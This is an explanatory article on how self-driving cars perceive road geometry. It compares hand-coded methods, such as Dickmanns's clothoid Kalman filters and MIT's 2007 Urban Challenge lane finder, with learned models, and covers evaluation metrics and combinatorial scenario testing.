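# Learned versus hand-coded perception of road geometry in autonomous driving

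## What must a self-driving car know about the road?

Road geometry is the position, shape and connections of the lanes, road edges and drivable surface around a vehicle. A self-driving car has to estimate it many times a second to plan a path. Engineers can write explicit rules for finding the road in sensor data, train a model on examples that people have labeled, or survey the road beforehand and store the result in a map. Many systems combine all three.

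Whether cars need the trained models is a separate question from whether those models work well enough to trust, because learned perception could be indispensable and still not be safe enough.

### Lane lines, road edges, drivable space and lane topology

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, sort the field's tasks by what each contributes to driving. Some describe the form of the road, some describe the space a car can use, and some read traffic rules from signs, signals and painted symbols. Road geometry takes in the form and the usable space. Within it, four things matter most:

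- **Lane lines** are the painted markings that divide streams of traffic.
- **Road edges** are the physical limits of the roadway, such as a kerb, a verge or a barrier.
- **Drivable space** is the surface a vehicle can physically and legally use at this moment, painted or not.
- **Lane topology** is the pattern of connections: which lanes continue, split, merge or end.

On an ordinary street, the lane lines, road edges, drivable space and topology agree so well that they look like one thing. They differ on a country road with no paint. A lane-line detector should report no lines there, but there is still a road to follow. Its edges may be a kerb or the line where asphalt meets grass, and the drivable space lies between them. The topology is a single strip carrying traffic both ways, with no markings to show it. Software that equates the road with the gap between two painted lines cannot find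 the road here, although most drivers would notice nothing odd.

When a row of cones closes one lane of a motorway, the paint and the kerb stay where they were, so a detector that reports the old lane lines is correct. But the drivable space is now one lane narrower, and the topology has changed, because a lane that used to continue now ends and its traffic must merge. Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *WZPlanner*, label the line of cones as a boundary separate from the lane boundary, because the two may not coincide. They add that a shoulder can temporarily become a travel lane, in which case the drivable space extends past the painted edge.

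Roadworks can rearrange far more than one lane. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, recorded a construction corridor of 6 to 7 km where a whole carriageway was closed and all traffic had to cross to the other side. The colour of temporary lane paint also varies by country, so a rule such as "follow the yellow line" does not work everywhere.

Zhao and colleagues warn that recognising asphalt is not enough to identify drivable space. A patch that looks like road may be unusable because of an obstacle, a traffic island or construction, or because the car cannot reach it. Topology is a separate difficulty at junctions, where the paint often stops and only convention defines the path from one lane to the next. A lane estimate accurate to a few centimetres can still lead the car into the wrong exit.

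### From sensors to steering

Cameras record colour and texture, so they are the main source for painted lines and symbols, but a single image does not measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, so it can measure the height step of a kerb or the face of a barrier, even where there is no paint. Radar is less affected by poor visibility, but Zhao and colleagues judge it rarely sufficient for fine detail. Satellite positioning, usually paired with motion sensors, locates the car rather than the road. The software uses that position to line up successive observations and to look up an HD map, a stored map of lanes, edges and markings accurate to centimetres.

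Xie and colleagues used a recording car with a full set of sensors: six cameras covering all directions, a lidar scanning 20 times a second with a range of up to 240 m, and corrected satellite positioning accurate to about 1 cm. Production cars often carry much less.

The software must then turn these readings into positions the car can steer by. A typical camera system first finds evidence of lines or edges in the image. It then converts image positions into metres on the ground, often as a bird's-eye (top-down) view, because parallel lane lines converge in a photograph. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual geometric conversion, which assumes flat ground. On a hill, this conversion puts the lines in the wrong place even when the detector located them correctly in the image.

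The perception system must output each lane line as a separate object, either an ordered list of points or the equation of a curve, and not just a set of coloured pixels. The planning software needs the lines in this form to compute a centreline between them, so that the car can steer down the middle of the lane. The planner uses the centreline, the drivable space and the positions of other road users to choose a trajectory, and a controller turns that into steering and braking. Some newer systems use one network trained to propose a trajectory directly from sensor data. Sahu and colleagues built one that also predicts the boundaries of the usable corridor, so an engineer can still inspect where it placed them.

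### Driver assistance and driverless operation

How good the road estimate must be depends on whether a person is there to correct it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary, with levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both. At these two levels, which are driver assistance in the broad sense, the human is still the driver and must supervise the feature, respond when it does something wrong, and do the rest of the driving.

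From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. A Level 3 system can still prompt a person to take over, and that person must be ready to do so. Level 4 and 5 systems must bring the car to a safe stop without human help if they cannot continue. In driverless operation, nobody on board is driving or standing by to drive. If the system misses a lane line, there is no supervising driver to correct the steering, so the system must detect the error itself or keep the car safe despite it.

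The other half of the specification is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to operate. SAE International gives the example of a low-speed motorway feature restricted to fair weather, good lane markings and no roadworks. Another is a Level 3 feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. It uses a map, its other sensors or the car in front to cover brief stretches of faded paint, but prompts the human to take over if the fading lasts. A narrow domain therefore makes perception easier, since a system confined to well-kept motorways can rely on lane markings more than a city taxi can.

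However, the road can change even within a vehicle's permitted area. SAE International also describes a Level 4 vehicle that encounters unannounced construction there and has to get a new path from a remote human. *WorkDrive* (2026) notes more generally that cones, barrels and arrow boards change the drivable space, so assumptions drawn from routine driving no longer hold.

Regulators have started to write these ideas into law. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, requiring the systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain, including geographic limits, road type, weather, lighting and traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone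 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### Hand-coded and learned are matters of degree

In hand-coded perception, engineers choose the image features, the model of the road's shape and the decision thresholds. In learned perception, training fits the features and decisions to example data. Most working systems combine the two, so it helps to ask of each component whether it is hand-coded or learned.

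A perception system needs features, the patterns that count as evidence of a line. An engineer can specify a colour range or a filter that responds to edges in a certain direction, or a network can learn its own filters. The system also needs a set of shapes that a road may take. An engineer might allow only parabolas, or clothoids (curves whose curvature changes at a constant rate), while a trained model can learn the shapes from examples. The system must then have a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough. This may be a fixed threshold or a trained confidence score, though a person usually still picks the score at which the car acts. Finally, the system needs an output format, which people nearly always choose.

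A learned system can still contain hand-coded assumptions about road geometry. Sahu and colleagues trained a neural network on data from a collection of 149,478 simulated and 5,178 real samples, but it must express every boundary as a cubic polynomial over a stated range. One output curve therefore cannot represent a right-angled corner in a row of barriers, however many corners appear in the training data. *HDMapNet* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an early system for drawing a local map while driving, combines learning and hand-coding differently. It uses a trained network to label the cells of a top-down grid, then hand-coded procedures to group the cells into separate lines, discard duplicates and join up the points.

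A system can also combine approaches at a higher level. Sahu and colleagues describe an earlier system for roadworks that uses rules to switch between following the map, the lane and the boundary of the work zone. They grant that such rules are transparent and easy to control, but object that the system must pick the right mode and that an unfamiliar layout may fit none of them.

### Training data, labels and distribution shift

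A learned system needs examples paired with answers, called labels. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the labels. For lane detection, a label might be a series of points along each line. TuSimple, a set of 6,408 motorway images, spaces these points every 10 pixels of image height. Another set, LLAMAS, uses labels generated automatically from HD maps.

Labels also reflect human decisions. He and colleagues note that most lane datasets mark the complete line even where a lorry hides part of it, so models learn to infer the hidden part. They also report that the widely used CULane dataset labels at most four lanes in any one image, while OpenLane labels up to 24. Models trained on the two datasets therefore learn different standards for which lanes to report.

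Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions it is used in. TuSimple's images come from motorways in stable light, so there is no reason to expect a model trained only on them to work on a wet city street at night. Kerb designs and painting conventions differ between countries, and *ROADWork* (2024) points out that images of work zones are rare in existing datasets. Zhao and colleagues include a measure of the effect of distribution shift, the share of the score lost in the new setting. A model that scores 60 on familiar roads and 45 on new ones has lost a quarter of its score.

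Hand-coded systems face a similar problem, since an engineer who has seen only white road markings may write a rule that works only for them. Engineers can read that rule, but they may not notice a gap in the training data until the model fails.

### How researchers score a road estimate

The usual measure for areas such as drivable space is intersection over union (IoU), the area that prediction and truth share divided by the area that either covers. If a road is 7 m wide and the prediction has the right width but sits half a metre too far to one side, the shared strip is 6.5 m wide and the combined strip is 7.5 m, which gives an IoU of 0.87. The same shift gives a 15 cm painted line an IoU of zero, so IoU suits surfaces better than thin lines.

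Lane benchmarks more often count hits and misses. Precision is the share of predicted lines that are correct, and recall is the share of true lines that the system found. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a road has four lines and a system predicts five, three of them correctly, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. Benchmarks define "correct" differently, so an F1 score means little without the name of the benchmark. TuSimple accepts a line if at least 85% of its points lie within 20 pixels of the truth, while OpenLane, which works in three dimensions, requires 75% of the points to lie within 1.5 m.

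Online mapping, in which the car predicts a local map of lanes and road edges as it drives, relies on Chamfer distance. In one direction, this is the average distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other:

$$d(P \to G) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\min_{g \in G}\lVert p-g\rVert$$

Let the true line $G$ run straight ahead, with points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 m. The predicted line $P$ runs 0.3 m to the right of it and stops a metre early, with points at 0, 1 and 2 m. Every predicted point is 0.3 m from its nearest true point, so the average distance from $P$ to $G$ is 0.3 m, and the missing metre does not increase it. From $G$ to $P$, the first three distances are also 0.3 m, but the last true point is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 1.04$ m from its nearest predicted point, which raises the average to 0.49 m.

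Researchers combine the two directions in different ways. Li and colleagues add them in their formula, which gives 0.79 m here, but average them in a table of results, which gives 0.39 m. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) squares each distance first, which gives 0.43 for the same pair of lines. With a limit of 0.5, the prediction fails under Li and colleagues' formula but passes under the other two methods.

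Mean average precision (mAP) is based on such limits. For each type of map element, the evaluator ranks predictions by the model's confidence and counts each one as a hit if its Chamfer distance falls below the limit. As more of the ranked list is included, recall rises and precision usually drops; average precision summarises precision across the levels of recall. Evaluators usually repeat this at limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m, then average over the limits and over lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings to get a score from 0 to 100. The standard test area reaches only 15 m to each side of the car and 30 m ahead and behind, according to *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026), and a car at motorway speed covers 30 m in about a second.

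A model can have a high mAP and still make errors that matter. Bencheikh Lehocine, Lilja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Chamfer Distance* that even at the tightest usual limit, a line half a metre out of place can count as fully correct. A car 2 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has only 75 cm to spare on each side, so half a metre is most of the margin. Chamfer distance also ignores how lanes connect, so separate topology measures count the correct links. Bencheikh Lehocine and colleagues propose a finer score that keeps the size of each error, and it ranked three well-known mapping models in the same order as average precision. This makes mAP reasonable for comparing two models, but much less reliable for judging whether either is good enough to steer by.

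## How does a hand-coded system find the road?

Ernst Dickmanns, a control engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, led one of the first groups to steer a car along a public road by camera. His "4-D approach" (three dimensions of space plus time), used to drive vans and cars on motorways from 1987, started from a mathematical model of the road and used the camera to adjust it. Twenty years later, a team from MIT built a hand-coded lane finder for city streets and entered it in a race for driverless cars. Their software collected evidence of paint and kerbs, then fitted lanes to that evidence.

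### A road described by a few numbers

Dickmanns (1986) noted in *Computer Vision in Road Vehicles* that a motorway, by definition, has lanes of a minimum width, limited curvature and slope, clear markings and no level crossings. A rural road guarantees none of these, so he proposed to automate motorways first and older kinds of road later.

The choice also kept the computing manageable. Dickmanns and Wuensche (1999) report in *Dynamic Vision for Perception and Control of Motion* that the camera-guided vehicles of the late 1970s typically stood still for a quarter of an hour while a computer analysed each image from scratch. Dickmanns wanted at least ten images a second of a visually simple scene, so that very little could change between images.

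Road builders join straights to circular bends with clothoids, which let a driver turn the wheel gradually, as Gackstatter, Thomas and colleagues (2010) explain in *Stable Road Lane Model Based on Clothoids*. On a clothoid, the curvature (one divided by the radius of the bend) is

$$c(l) = c_0 + c_1 l$$

Here $l$ is the distance along the road, $c_0$ is the curvature at the car and $c_1$ is the rate at which the curvature changes with $l$. Both $c_0$ and $c_1$ are zero on a straight road, while only $c_1$ is zero on a circular bend.

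Integrating the curvature gives the road's heading, and integrating the heading gives its sideways position. For gentle bends the result is approximately

$$y = y_0 + \theta x + \frac{c_0 x^2}{2} + \frac{c_1 x^3}{6}$$

where $x$ is the distance ahead, $y$ is how far to the side the line lies, $y_0$ is its offset beside the car, and $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the road in radians.

On a bend with a radius of 500 m, $c_0$ is 1/500 per metre. If $y_0$, $\theta$ and $c_1$ are zero, the line has moved 0.6 m to the side at 25 m ahead and $50^2/(2 \times 500) = 2.5$ m at 50 m. If the bend also tightens from a radius of 500 m to 400 m over those 50 m, $c_1$ is 0.00001 per square metre and the last term adds another 21 cm at 50 m.

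Together with a lane width, these few numbers describe both sides of the lane as far as the camera can see. Gackstatter and colleagues point out that two clothoids of changing curvature can never be exactly parallel, so the left and right lines cannot both be clothoids. Lützeler and Dickmanns (2000) avoided this small problem in *EMS-Vision* by modelling the centreline as a clothoid and measuring the width at right angles to it.

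### One cycle of the Kalman filter

The software uses a Kalman filter to keep these numbers up to date from noisy images while the car moves. This algorithm predicts a system's state, compares the prediction with a measurement and corrects the estimate. *Dynamic Monocular Machine Vision* (Dickmanns and Graefe, 1988) describes the cycle for a single camera.

To **predict the road**, the software moves its model forward using the car's speed and steering. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car covers 2 m in each 0.08 s cycle. On a circular bend, $c_0$ stays at 1/500, or 0.00200. On the tightening bend above, it would rise by 2 × 0.00001, to 0.00202.

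**The software predicts where the edges appear in the image** by projecting the model road into the camera's view. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a flat road, a line 2.5 m to the side and 50 m ahead appears $1000 \times 2.5/50 = 50$ pixels from the centre. Projecting from road to image gives a single answer, whereas many different scenes could have produced the same image.

The software searches for the road edge only near its predicted position. In an example from Dickmanns and Graefe, the search region covers 3% of the image. Within it, the software slides a small pattern of +1s and −1s along five short paths that cross the predicted edge. The match is strongest where dark road meets bright paint. The whole search took less than 33 milliseconds on an Intel 8086, a processor from the 1970s.

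In Dickmanns and Graefe's example, one of the five search paths misses the white line, which is faint at that spot, and finds the edge of the pavement instead. They argued that a fast search with occasional errors can work better overall than a slow, careful one, because the search usually finds the line again within a few images and later stages can discard the stray point.

**Correct the estimate.** Suppose the search finds the edge at 54 pixels instead of 50. The correction is

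$$\hat{s} = s^* + K(z - z^*)$$

where $s^*$ is the predicted state of the road and car, $z$ is the measured edge position, $z^*$ is the predicted one and $K$ is the gain, which sets how strongly the software reacts to the difference. If curvature alone were to blame, an error of 4 pixels at 50 m would mean that $c_0$ was too low by 0.00016. When the prediction and the measurement are equally uncertain, the filter applies half of that, so $c_0$ becomes 0.00208 and the estimated radius falls from 500 m to 481 m. If the measurement's variance is three times the prediction's, the filter applies only a quarter.

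A single edge cannot show which of the numbers was wrong. But dividing the road formula by $x$ gives the line's position in the image:

$$z = 1000\left(\frac{y_0}{x} + \theta + \frac{c_0 x}{2} + \frac{c_1 x^2}{6}\right)$$

An error in the car's offset mainly shifts nearby edges in the image, an error in heading shifts all edges equally, and an error in curvature shifts distant edges most. The filter can therefore use edges at several distances to correct offset, heading and curvature together. The filter needs only the latest image and the current estimate, so the computer does not have to store past images.

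In *A Curvature-based Scheme for Improving Road Vehicle Guidance by Computer Vision*, Dickmanns and Zapp (1987) found that estimating curvature improved steering by removing a steady error in bends. In *Recursive 3-D road and relative ego-state recognition*, Dickmanns and Mysliwetz (1992) added vertical curvature so that the model could follow hills. Their version estimated nine road and vehicle parameters 25 times a second on five Intel processors, and they tested it on a hilly country road.

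### From an empty motorway to Denmark

In August 1987 the group's five-ton van, VaMoRs, reached its top speed of 96 km/h on an empty stretch of Autobahn. Dickmanns and Graefe report that it drove the whole stretch, more than 20 km, several times in both directions without the safety driver intervening. The group's project page, *A.3.1 Road recognition and vehicle guidance*, attributes much of this success to the curvature model and reports that rival systems of the time drove at a tenth of that speed or less.

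*Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision* (Dickmanns, 1997) reports that the van later drove on minor unsealed roads at up to 50 km/h. In 1994 the group and Daimler-Benz showed two converted Mercedes saloons in ordinary three-lane traffic near Paris. The cars kept their lane at up to 130 km/h and changed lanes once the safety driver agreed. *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (Dickmanns, 2015) adds that manoeuvres like these worked only in favourable surroundings and light.

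The longest test came in 1995, when the group's saloon, VaMP, travelled from Munich to Odense in Denmark. The computer drove more than 1,600 km, reached nearly 180 km/h, and covered almost 160 km in its longest unbroken stretch. Most recorded deviations from the intended path were under 20 cm. Dickmanns says the system succeeded on about 95% of the distance over which the group tried it.

Roadworks caused many of the interruptions. In Germany, yellow temporary lines take precedence over the white ones, which stay on the road. VaMP's black-and-white cameras recorded both as the same grey, so the software lost the lane and shut off. An automatic restart failed for the same reason, and a person had to drive to the end of the roadworks. This happened because the engineers had left out colour, the one feature that distinguished valid lines from invalid ones, and not because of a fault in the clothoid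 or the filter.

Dickmanns (2002) judged in *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* that edge detection with a curvature model and recursive estimation (the predict-and-correct cycle) had become the standard way to find lanes. Neural networks, which Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN had used for steering, seemed to have disappeared from the field. Clothoid filters remain in use. Elster and Henrysson (2026) propose one in *Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering for Road Geometry Estimation Using Multi-Source Observations* for driver assistance on roads with snow-covered or worn markings.

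### Finding paint on city streets

City streets have sharper bends, more junctions and less reliable paint than motorways. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, driverless cars followed a course in California that included town streets, steep dirt roads and a stretch of highway. About 50 vehicles, some with human drivers, shared the roads. *Finding Multiple Lanes in Urban Road Networks with Vision and Lidar* (Huang, Moore and colleagues, 2009) describes the lane finder in MIT's entry, which carried five cameras and thirteen lidars.

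The software first looks for painted lines, which it identifies mainly by their width. A line's width in the image is the focal length times its real width, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10 cm line is 10 pixels wide at 10 m, 2 pixels at 50 m and 1 pixel at 100 m. Each row of the image shows the ground at a different distance, so the software uses a filter of a different width for each row. The filter gives positive weight to the pixels in the middle and negative weight to those on either side, so a bright strip of the right width produces a strong response and plain asphalt produces almost none. The software skips any row where the filter would be narrower than one pixel, which in this example means everything beyond 100 m.

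The software then keeps the local peaks in the response and discards any weaker than 4% of the maximum possible. The team set that figure by hand to remove peaks in low-contrast parts of the image. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, an ideal line has to be about 10 levels brighter than the road to pass. Worn paint only 8 levels brighter would be discarded, even if a person could still see it.

Next, the software works out which way the line runs at each peak. It uses the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives of the filter response $F$:

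$$H = \begin{bmatrix} F_{xx} & F_{xy} \\ F_{xy} & F_{yy} \end{bmatrix}$$

The response changes sharply across a painted line and hardly at all along it, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue points across the line, at right angles to the line's direction.

The software must now join the detected points, each of which has a direction, into lines. It starts from 100 points near the bottom of the image, where the road is closest and clearest. From each one, it draws a smooth curve, called a spline, to every point between 50 and 60 pixels away, matching the directions at both ends. It keeps the curve that passes closest to other detected points and repeats the search from the new end. The line stops when a new piece lies more than 3 pixels, on average, from the nearest points. Huang and colleagues set this stage to accept too many lines because later stages could remove false ones but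 could not recover missing ones.

A second paint detector ran alongside the first. It looked for pairs of roughly parallel edges that enclosed a brighter strip of the right width, and fitted parabolas to them. It was faster than the first and gave smoother curves, but it was less reliable at long range, where the paint was only a few pixels wide.

Many other things look like painted lines, including fences, guard rails and the trim on other cars. The team used lidar to locate solid objects and ignored any lines detected on them. They also calculated the sun's position from the date, the time and the car's location, and deleted lines that pointed towards it, because these usually came from lens flare.

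### From paint and kerbs to lanes

The software also used lidar to detect kerbs. It divided the ground into cells and marked a cell as rough if the height changed a lot over a short distance. It then traced rays outwards from the car and recorded the first change from smooth to rough along each one as a possible road edge. The side of a passing car also counted as rough, so the software ignored height steps in any cell it had ever classified as smooth.

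To turn paint and kerbs into lanes, the software built a top-down map of the evidence that each point lay on the centre of a lane. A painted line contributed

$$f(r) = -e^{-r^2/0.42} + e^{-(r-1.83)^2/0.14}$$

at a distance of $r$ metres. This is about −1 on the line itself, since nobody drives centred on the paint, and about +1 at a distance of 1.83 m, which is half of a 3.66 m lane. Kerbs contributed only the negative part, because the detector sometimes reported kerbs that did not exist. Older detections counted for less.

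In a lane 3.66 m wide, the scores from the two lines add up to about 2 along the true centre, which forms a ridge in the map. The software repeatedly picked three ridge points at random, fitted a parabola through them and kept the parabolas with the most support from other points, up to five.

The last stage combined these centrelines with a map. DARPA had given every team a list of GPS coordinates along each lane, often so far apart that a straight line between two of them ran through trees. Huang and colleagues relied on this map for the number of lanes but gave little weight to its lane positions. They opposed relying on detailed stored maps, which can go out of date. The software moved each mapped lane towards the centreline the sensors had found. Where it had no confident estimate, it interpolated between the nearest points where it did.

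### How the MIT system performed

MIT's car completed the 90 km course at up to 40 km/h, and it never left or entered a lane unintentionally. To measure the lane finder on its own, the team marked the true lanes on aerial photographs and compared them with the software's estimates at each moment.

The estimated centreline was off by an average of 57 cm just in front of the car and 70 cm at 50 m ahead. Where the software reported high confidence, the average error fell to 40 cm. Most lanes on the course were 4 to 5 m wide, so a 2 m wide car could be 57 cm off centre and still have at least 43 cm to spare. In a 3.5 m lane, it would have had only 18 cm.

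Part of this error came from the assumed lane width. In a 4.5 m lane, the true centre is 2.25 m from each line and scores about 0.57 in the evidence map. A point 1.83 m from either line scores about 1.0, so the strongest evidence lies 42 cm off centre. Huang and colleagues observed that the estimate tended to follow one line and stay 1.83 m away from it.

The software had a high-confidence visual estimate of its lane at least 1 m ahead for 65% of the distance driven, and it interpolated for the other 35%. The estimate reached more than 30 m ahead for only about 6.5% of the distance, and a car at 40 km/h covers 30 m in under three seconds.

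At 10 m ahead, combining perception with the map was on average 10 cm more accurate than drawing straight lines between the map's points, and 22 cm more accurate where confidence was high. On tight bends the gain was almost a metre. On straight roads the map was already good, and the sensors mostly added noise. Before they were combined with the map, the centrelines from the sensors were much rougher, with an average error of 129 cm at 10 m, and 4.5% of their points lay more than 5 m from any real lane. The system finished the race using sensors and map together, so its success is weaker evidence of how well hand-coded perception would do alone.

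Huang and colleagues list the conditions in which the visual estimate failed:

- **Strong tree shadows** hid the paint. This was the most common failure.
- **Dirt roads and roads with faint or no paint** gave the paint detectors nothing to find, even where there were clear kerbs.
- **The highway** defeated the system almost entirely. The lane was much wider than 3.66 m, and most of the stretch ran uphill, so the flat-ground conversion misplaced the paint.

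The highway result surprised Huang and colleagues, since highways are usually the easy case. In nearly all the shadow failures, though, the software reported no confidence and did not output a false lane. The team concluded that the method was not yet suitable for real-world use, and added that it could not handle rain or snow.

### Scenes that break the assumptions

Each rule in the two systems relies on a regularity in roads that ordinary scenes can lack. Some of the failures below happened in tests, while others follow from how the rules work.

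| Assumption | A scene that breaks it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Paint is brighter than the road | Worn white lines on pale concrete | Follows from MIT's filter |
| Brightness is enough to identify a valid line | Yellow roadworks lines beside old white ones | Happened to VaMP in 1995 |
| Light falls fairly evenly on the road | Tree shadows across a street | Happened to MIT's car |
| A line is about 10 cm wide | A line half covered by sand | Follows from MIT's filter |
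| The ground ahead is flat | A long uphill stretch | Happened to MIT's car |
| A lane is about 3.66 m wide | A wide highway lane | Happened to MIT's car |
| A step in height marks the road's edge | Grass level with the asphalt | Follows from MIT's kerb rule |
| Curvature changes steadily | A turn at a T-junction | Described by Lützeler and Dickmanns |
| Each image closely resembles the last | Sudden darkness under a bridge | Described by Dickmanns and Graefe |

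Engineers can fix many of these problems. Dickmanns's group planned to add a colour camera after the Odense trip, and Huang and colleagues proposed estimating lane width and slope instead of treating them as constant. For junctions, Lützeler and Dickmanns wrote a separate model that includes the widths of both roads, the angle between them and the radius of the corner. VaMoRs used it to turn off onto side roads on an unmarked campus. But that model also relies on assumptions, and Lützeler and Dickmanns left junctions with several branches to future work.

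### What hand-coding does well

Neither system needed a large set of labelled images. Their designers took the shape of the road from road-building rules and the widths of paint and lanes from published standards, and they set the thresholds by trial and error. By 1997 the Munich group's two main vehicles had driven only about 10,000 km automatically. The MIT team still had to label the true lanes along the whole course to measure their system's accuracy.

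A model of the road and car also keeps the estimates physically consistent. A car cannot jump a metre sideways between two images, so the software can treat a measurement that implies such a jump as an error. The model can also maintain the estimate when no lane lines are detected. Gackstatter and colleagues, who used a separate Kalman filter for each line, tested this by ignoring all detected lines for ten seconds on a city street at about 50 km/h. With only the car's motion and a good map, their estimate of the lines ended up less than 1 m out. With a poor map, it drifted so far that it implied several lane changes that had never happened. A physically consistent estimate can therefore still be wrong, and the error may be harder to notice when it builds up smoothly than when it appears suddenly.

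Engineers can also inspect the errors. Lützeler and Dickmanns tracked the share of expected edges that the software found and the average distance between the edges' predicted and actual positions. A low share suggests a bad image or the wrong road model, and large distances suggest an error in the assumed shape or motion. As VaMoRs approached a T-junction, the share at times dropped to zero while the side road was still too small in the image, then stayed above 75% once the software was tracking that road.

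Huang and colleagues could likewise trace the highway failure to two assumptions, the lane width and the flat ground, and say what to change, but only after the race. Although both assumptions were written in the code, nobody had foreseen that the highway would violate them.

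## Can rules cover every kind of road scene?

The MIT team knew how to fix the two assumptions that had failed on the highway, but a third might have failed on the next unfamiliar road. Whether such fixes ever end depends on how many kinds of road scene exist and how many a single rule can handle.

### Six layers of a road scene

PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated motorway driving, sorted the contents of a scene into layers. Engineers could then choose test scenes systematically instead of driving until they had encountered enough of them. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) adapted the scheme to city streets in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*.

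| Layer | Contents | Example that matters for road geometry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lane layout, slope, surface, permanent markings and signs | A cobbled street with no paint |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guard rails, street lamps | A guard rail that looks like a painted line |
| 3. Temporary changes | Cones, roadworks signs, temporary or covered markings | Yellow lines beside old white ones |
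| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | A lorry that hides a lane line |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy surfaces | Low sun straight ahead |
| 6. Digital information | States of traffic lights, wireless messages | A warning that a road has closed |

PEGASUS had put signs and markings in layer 2. Scholtes and colleagues moved them to layer 1 and gave roadside objects their own layer, because city streets have so many of them.

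The same cause can appear in several layers. Snow that hides a lane line for a whole scene belongs in layer 3, snow that gradually hides it belongs in layer 4, and the snowfall itself belongs in layer 5. Scholtes and colleagues also state that anything in one layer can affect the others. An engineer therefore cannot finish the rules for one layer before starting on the next.

### Nearly ten million combinations

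Take ten factors from these layers: the road's curvature, slope, surface and type of edge, the state of its paint, any roadworks, the density of traffic, the weather, the brightness of the light and the direction of the sun. Give each factor five values, such as clear, cloudy, rain, fog and snow for the weather. The number of combinations is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

An engineer who looked at one combination every second without a break would need 113 days to see them all. An eleventh factor with five values would raise that to 565 days.

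Five values per factor is also coarse, since curvature varies continuously and "worn paint" can mean anything from slightly faded to almost gone. The order of scenes also matters, and there are about 95 trillion ways for one of these combinations to follow another. For example, a camera that has just left a dark tunnel may produce a worse image than one that has been in daylight for an hour.

Some of the combinations are duplicates or cannot occur. For example, the direction of the sun makes no difference at midnight. A narrow operational design domain removes many more. Even so, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats a complete list of driving situations as impossible and calls for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design.

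### How much one rule can cover

However, a single rule can cover many scenes without listing them. The clothoid equation describes infinitely many bends with two numbers, and MIT's paint filter used one formula for lines at every distance.

Ten factors with five values each have about 9.8 million combinations, but if each factor could be handled separately, they would need at most 50 pieces of code. The number of combinations alone is therefore not enough to prove that rules must fail. Even small greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels have far more possible combinations, since each of their roughly 50,000 pixels has its own brightness, yet simple edge filters still find lines in them.

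But the clothoid equation describes only gentle bends, not T-junctions or the appearance of the paint. The count of 50 also assumes that the factors act separately. A threshold that works on wet roads by day and dry roads at night may fail on wet roads at night, when headlights and street lamps reflect off the surface. Whether rules can cope depends largely on how often failures occur only when factors combine, and on how many factors must combine.

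### Testing pairs and triples

Software testers have studied this question for decades. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) summarise the evidence in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute. In a NASA database application, 67% of the failures needed only one particular input value to trigger them, 93% needed a combination of at most two, and 98% at most three. The other applications they compared, which included medical devices, a web browser and a server, showed a similar pattern, and no failure needed a combination of more than six values.

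If most failures involve only two or three factors, testers can cover all the pairs or triples without trying every complete combination. They use a covering array, a table in which each row is one test and every pair (or triple) of values appears in at least one row. NIST gives a small example with four factors of two values each. Applied to roads, it could look like this:

| Test | Surface | Light | Lane lines | Weather |
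|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dark asphalt | Day | Permanent only | Dry |
| 2 | Dark asphalt | Night | Temporary too | Wet |
| 3 | Pale concrete | Day | Temporary too | Wet |
| 4 | Pale concrete | Night | Permanent only | Wet |
| 5 | Pale concrete | Night | Temporary too | Dry |

Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 24. These five tests cover all 24, whereas testing every combination of all four factors would take 16 tests. The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. For ten factors with two values each, Kuhn and colleagues show an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of values for any three factors, compared with 1,024 tests for every combination of all ten.

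With ten factors of five values each, any two factors have 25 combinations, so covering all pairs takes at least 25 tests. Covering all triples takes at least 125. The actual test sets are somewhat larger, but Kuhn and colleagues report that their size grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. An eleventh factor therefore adds very few tests, even though it multiplies the total number of possible combinations by five.

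Driving researchers use the method too. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) calls it a cornerstone of scenario testing. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) builds a small test set using covering arrays for pairs or triples, then adds cases at the limits of the permitted values. *WM-Cov* (2026) scores a set of simulated drives by the shares of single categories and of pairs that it includes, on the grounds that driving failures often come from interactions. A set that includes 80% of the categories and 60% of the pairs scores 70% if the two shares count equally.

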